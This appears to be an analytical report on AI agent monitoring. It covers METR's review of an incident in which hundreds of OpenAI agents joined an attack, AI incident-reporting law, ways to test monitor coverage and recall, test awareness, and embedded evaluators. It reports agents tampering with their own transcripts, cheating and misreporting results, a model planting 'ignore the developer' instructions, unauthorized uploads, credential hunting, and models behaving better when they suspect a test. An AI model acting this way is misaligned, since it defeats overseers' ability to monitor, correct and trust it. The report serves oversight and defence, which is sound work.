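OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

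The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

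Most transcripts were millions of text fragments long. Even at one million each, reading all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model produced over a thousand pages. In one case it missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and in another it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its analysis also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

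GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A reviewer from another model family would have reduced this risk, though the investigators would still have had to trust summaries they couldn't fully check.

The investigators' access was also limited. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators couldn't question the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR still doesn't know why. METR also found that some agents had tampered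 with parts of their own transcripts, while OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its monitors read.

METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, response or plans, and did not see the company's report before publication. The investigation therefore explains what the agents did but can't confirm the claim that an alert came more than a day early. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that wanting other companies to invite such reviews influenced some judgement calls about the text.

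OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it first planned. For the original two-day visit, it selected about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the main board.

### Duties to monitor and report

An incident report usually comes too late to stop the incident, but it can warn others who run similar systems. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the insurer's overpayments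 would be unlikely to qualify.

The provider must inform the authorities before investigating in ways that alter the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This is another reason to copy the evidence before a repair.

The US state laws focus on companies that develop the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the main reporting deadlines in New York and California, and California's SB 53 adds a shorter one for emergencies.

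| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
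| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act dates are the ones the Digital Omnibus set for the rules on high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect without those rules.

These laws may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the breach injured nobody. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the internal model that carried out most of the breach. In another incident, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own content. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident was not clearly either,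 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for such cases in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay any disclosure. An employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, so the company still makes the final decision.

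The first six reports describe models that hid mistakes, looked for leaked credentials and uploaded files to public websites without permission. One unreleased model added instructions to ignore its developer to summaries of its earlier work, and OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI may therefore have discovered some of the behaviour long after it happened.

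The framework sets deadlines for publishing incidents but not for stopping them. An employee who sees agents reaching the internet without permission still needs a rule that pauses the test, or a colleague on call with the authority to pause it.

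## Testing what the monitoring misses

A response can start only when an alert arrives. Suppose the claims software company, whose agents complete a million runs a day, receives no alerts for a week. The agents may have done nothing wrong, but the monitor may also be unable to detect what they did, or somebody may have switched it off.

The usual number of alerts helps to tell these cases apart. If people normally receive about 19 alerts a day, a day with none almost certainly means that the monitor is broken. A narrower check, such as the insurer's rule against paying unknown accounts, might average one alert every ten days. The chance of a silent week from a working monitor is $e^{-0.7}$, or about 50%, so a silent week is almost no evidence either way. The company therefore has to test the monitor deliberately.

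| Possible reason for the silence | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The agents did no harm | Random review of unflagged runs |
| The monitor doesn't recognise the harm | Seeded faults and replays of past incidents |
| The monitor is off | Regular test signals |
| Some runs never reach the monitor | A count of monitored runs in each place where agents work |
| Alerts go out but nobody acts on them | Response drills |

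### Test signals and response drills

Every ten minutes, the company can send a dummy run through the monitor. The run tries to pay an account that no customer supplied, using a copy of the payment tool that isn't connected to the bank. A separate program waits for the monitor's alert and phones the engineer on call if none arrives within five minutes. A broken monitor goes unnoticed for at most 15 minutes, or about 10,400 real runs, compared with a possible seven million if the company tested it manually once a week.

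The dummy run should enter where ordinary runs enter, and its alert should reach the engineer's phone. A signal from the monitor's own machine shows only that the machine is on, but the fault may be in the queue that delivers the runs.

The agents must not be able to change any of this equipment. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should treat agents' transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. He notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence because current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do.

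Drills test how staff respond to alerts. Once a month, at a random hour, a manager sends a realistic alert through the normal channel and times each step of the response. During a drill, the stop should apply only to test accounts, so that no customer's payment is delayed. Some drills should use ambiguous evidence, like the network scan that OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to act on in June. Meeting the time limit in twelve consecutive drills is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

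A drill should time the whole response. Rein links to an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that. A drill that stopped timing when somebody opened the alert would have missed by far the longest delay.

### Measuring coverage

A dummy run proves that one route leads to the monitor. To find the others, the company has to list every place where its agents run and compare the number of runs there with the number that the monitor reviewed. The total should come from an independent source, such as the model provider's bill, because the monitor has no record of runs it never received. The result might look like this:

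| Where agents run | Runs a day | Monitored | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' claims | 1,000,000 | 998,000 | 99.8% |
| Coding agents used by staff | 20,000 | 15,000 | 75% |
| Tests before release | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| Contractors' accounts | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

Overall coverage is 96%, but this average obscures the worst gaps. The monitor receives only 75% of coding-agent runs, so if its recall is 90% on the runs it receives, its recall across all coding-agent runs is about $0.75 \times 0.9 = 68\%$. Coding agents can change the payment tool, so one unmonitored run could do more harm than thousands of unmonitored claims. Test systems belong on the list too, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

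Few developers have let outsiders measure their monitoring coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks inside OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, in which Rein and Kaufman could read internal code and the monitor's instructions and interview about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, which leaves 6% to 25% ineligible.

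For OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents, the eligible share was 99.2%. But the monitor skipped one type of event, which left about 10% of eligible traffic unmonitored from May to July, so the share actually monitored was closer to 89%. OpenAI's staff had found this gap before the review and fixed it during the review. When the review began, the monitor also didn't cover reinforcement-learning runs.

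Monitoring can also miss whole groups of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A count of checked conversations by user group would have shown zero for contractors in the first week.

Ordinary software changes have removed monitoring without anyone intending it, so the company should repeat the count after every release.

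### Seeded faults and replayed incidents

A seeded fault is one that somebody introduces on purpose to test whether the monitor detects it. The insurer can restore the outdated clause in a copy of its database and process old claims with that copy. The software company can write 100 harmful runs and mix them with ordinary ones. If the monitor flags 90 of the harmful runs, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 95%.

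Replays use the stored traces of real incidents. The insurer can feed its monitor the traces from the morning after the index rebuild and check that the monitor raises an alert on the first water-damage claim. The insurer should repeat this test whenever it changes the monitor, because a new version can miss failures that the old one caught. OpenAI tests its own monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system.

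Both methods tend to overestimate how much the monitor catches. Its builders have usually studied the past incidents, and the seeded faults can only include those that somebody thought of. As Owotogbe and colleagues point out, evidence from one type of change doesn't establish robustness under other types. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of harm of the kinds the company foresaw and 40% of all other harm. If unforeseen kinds make up 30% of real harm, the overall recall is 78.5%. If they make up 60%, it is 62%. The seeded test gives 95% in both cases, and nobody knows the real mix. Even for a foreseen kind of harm, the result depends on how well the testers prepare, as AISI's tests with optimised attacks showed.

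The company can get some idea of how the monitor handles kinds of harm it wasn't tuned on by leaving one kind out during tuning, then testing on it. The company should also record every harmful run discovered in other ways. If complaints and bank records reveal 20 such runs in a year and the monitor had flagged 12 of them, its recall on harm that customers or the bank can notice is around 60%. That estimate excludes harm that nobody notices.

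### Reviewing runs that the monitor did not flag

Random review doesn't require anyone to imagine the fault in advance. Reviewers draw $n$ unflagged runs at random and read them. If a share $p$ of all unflagged runs is harmful, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

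So if 3,000 runs contain no problem, the true rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 harmful runs in a million. At ten minutes a review and €40 an hour, the figures are:

| Clean reviews | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful runs a day that the monitor could be missing | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | €2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | €20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | €200,000 |
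| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | €2 million |

Suppose the monitor catches nine harmful runs a day. After 3,000 clean reviews, its recall could still be anywhere from less than 1% ($9/1{,}009$) to 100%. Showing that the rate of missed harmful runs is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean reviews, and even then the monitor could be missing ten a day, for a recall of only 47%. Most companies can't do that much human review.

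The company can learn more from 3,000 reviews by drawing them from the riskiest runs. Suppose 20,000 runs a day change a customer's bank details or pay a new account. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 random unflagged runs from this group, the monitor is probably missing no more than about 20 harmful runs a day in it. This limit applies only to that group, so the company still needs a small sample of everything else.

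The company could also spread the reviews over a month, at 100 a day. The limit would then apply to the month's average, and may no longer hold if the company changes the model or the monitor halfway through.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they recognise 80%, the limit after 3,000 clean reviews rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. A language model could read 300,000 runs much more cheaply, but the calculation would then have to account for the model's recall, and the model may miss the same kinds of problems as the monitor.

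People can also miss problems that a program has flagged. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that automatic graders had marked as cheating. At first the graders seemed to have bugs, because the model's account of its work was convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used.

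### Models that recognise tests

Developers also use staged trials, which give an agent an opportunity to misbehave in an artificial setting. These trials are less informative if the agent suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment also discusses test awareness in connection with how well fixed tests predict behaviour elsewhere.

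Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real situations of a certain kind but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, 1,000 trials will produce about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 50. This is a pessimistic reading of AISI's figure, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspecting a test affects what its models do. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of the test had shaped an important choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the judge found it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour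 changed or in which direction.

Agents may behave better or worse in tests than in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable production work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it an incorrect purpose substantially changed the rate in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

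peralice found a strong effect from a single sentence, which told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this sentence added, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, at 53% instead of 57%. The sentence hints at the purpose of the test, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain announcement did not. peralice tested one artificial environment over a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

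The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about how much staged trials can prove. This matters for testing monitors as well as agents. An agent that suspects a test may refuse to do anything harmful, leaving the monitor nothing to detect, or it may write that the scenario looks artificial, giving the monitor an unrealistic clue. Reviewing random samples of real traffic and replaying real incidents largely avoid this problem. A monitor that is itself a language model may still recognise seeded cases, so the company should mix them into ordinary traffic and check whether the monitor's reasoning mentions a test.

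### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it does know about. It considers these protections only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

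*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

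METR based this review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it had Anthropic's description of the monitoring but no direct evidence of its own, such as a coverage count or the results of faults it had planted. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check. Good evidence about the monitoring would stay valid somewhat longer than a judgement based on a model's limited capabilities, which has to be renewed for every stronger model.

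### For and against embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore since given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

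OpenAI has a similar programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors.

The main argument for embedding evaluators inside a company is that they can find out things outsiders can't. For example, nobody could have estimated OpenAI's monitoring coverage without reading its code. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect agents running outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. The last claim needs checking because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

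Reviewers with more access can also reach less reassuring conclusions. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. She worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, so she is partly describing her own work, but her argument also sets a demanding standard for METR.

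METR's later work for Anthropic fell short of that standard. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the rest.

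Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

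The terms of a pilot at OpenAI support both sides. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. However, OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results on models used only inside the company. The public will therefore learn least about internal models, even though one of them carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

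Embedded evaluators are worth having as investigators because they have already found gaps that no outsider could have measured. But a company that can end their access shouldn't present them as a check comparable to a regulator. Some of the most useful evidence is easy to publish and would reveal little to competitors: the share of runs a company monitors in each setting, the share of seeded faults its monitor catches, and the number of unflagged runs people have reviewed. The insurer can ask its software supplier for these three figures before it renews the contract.
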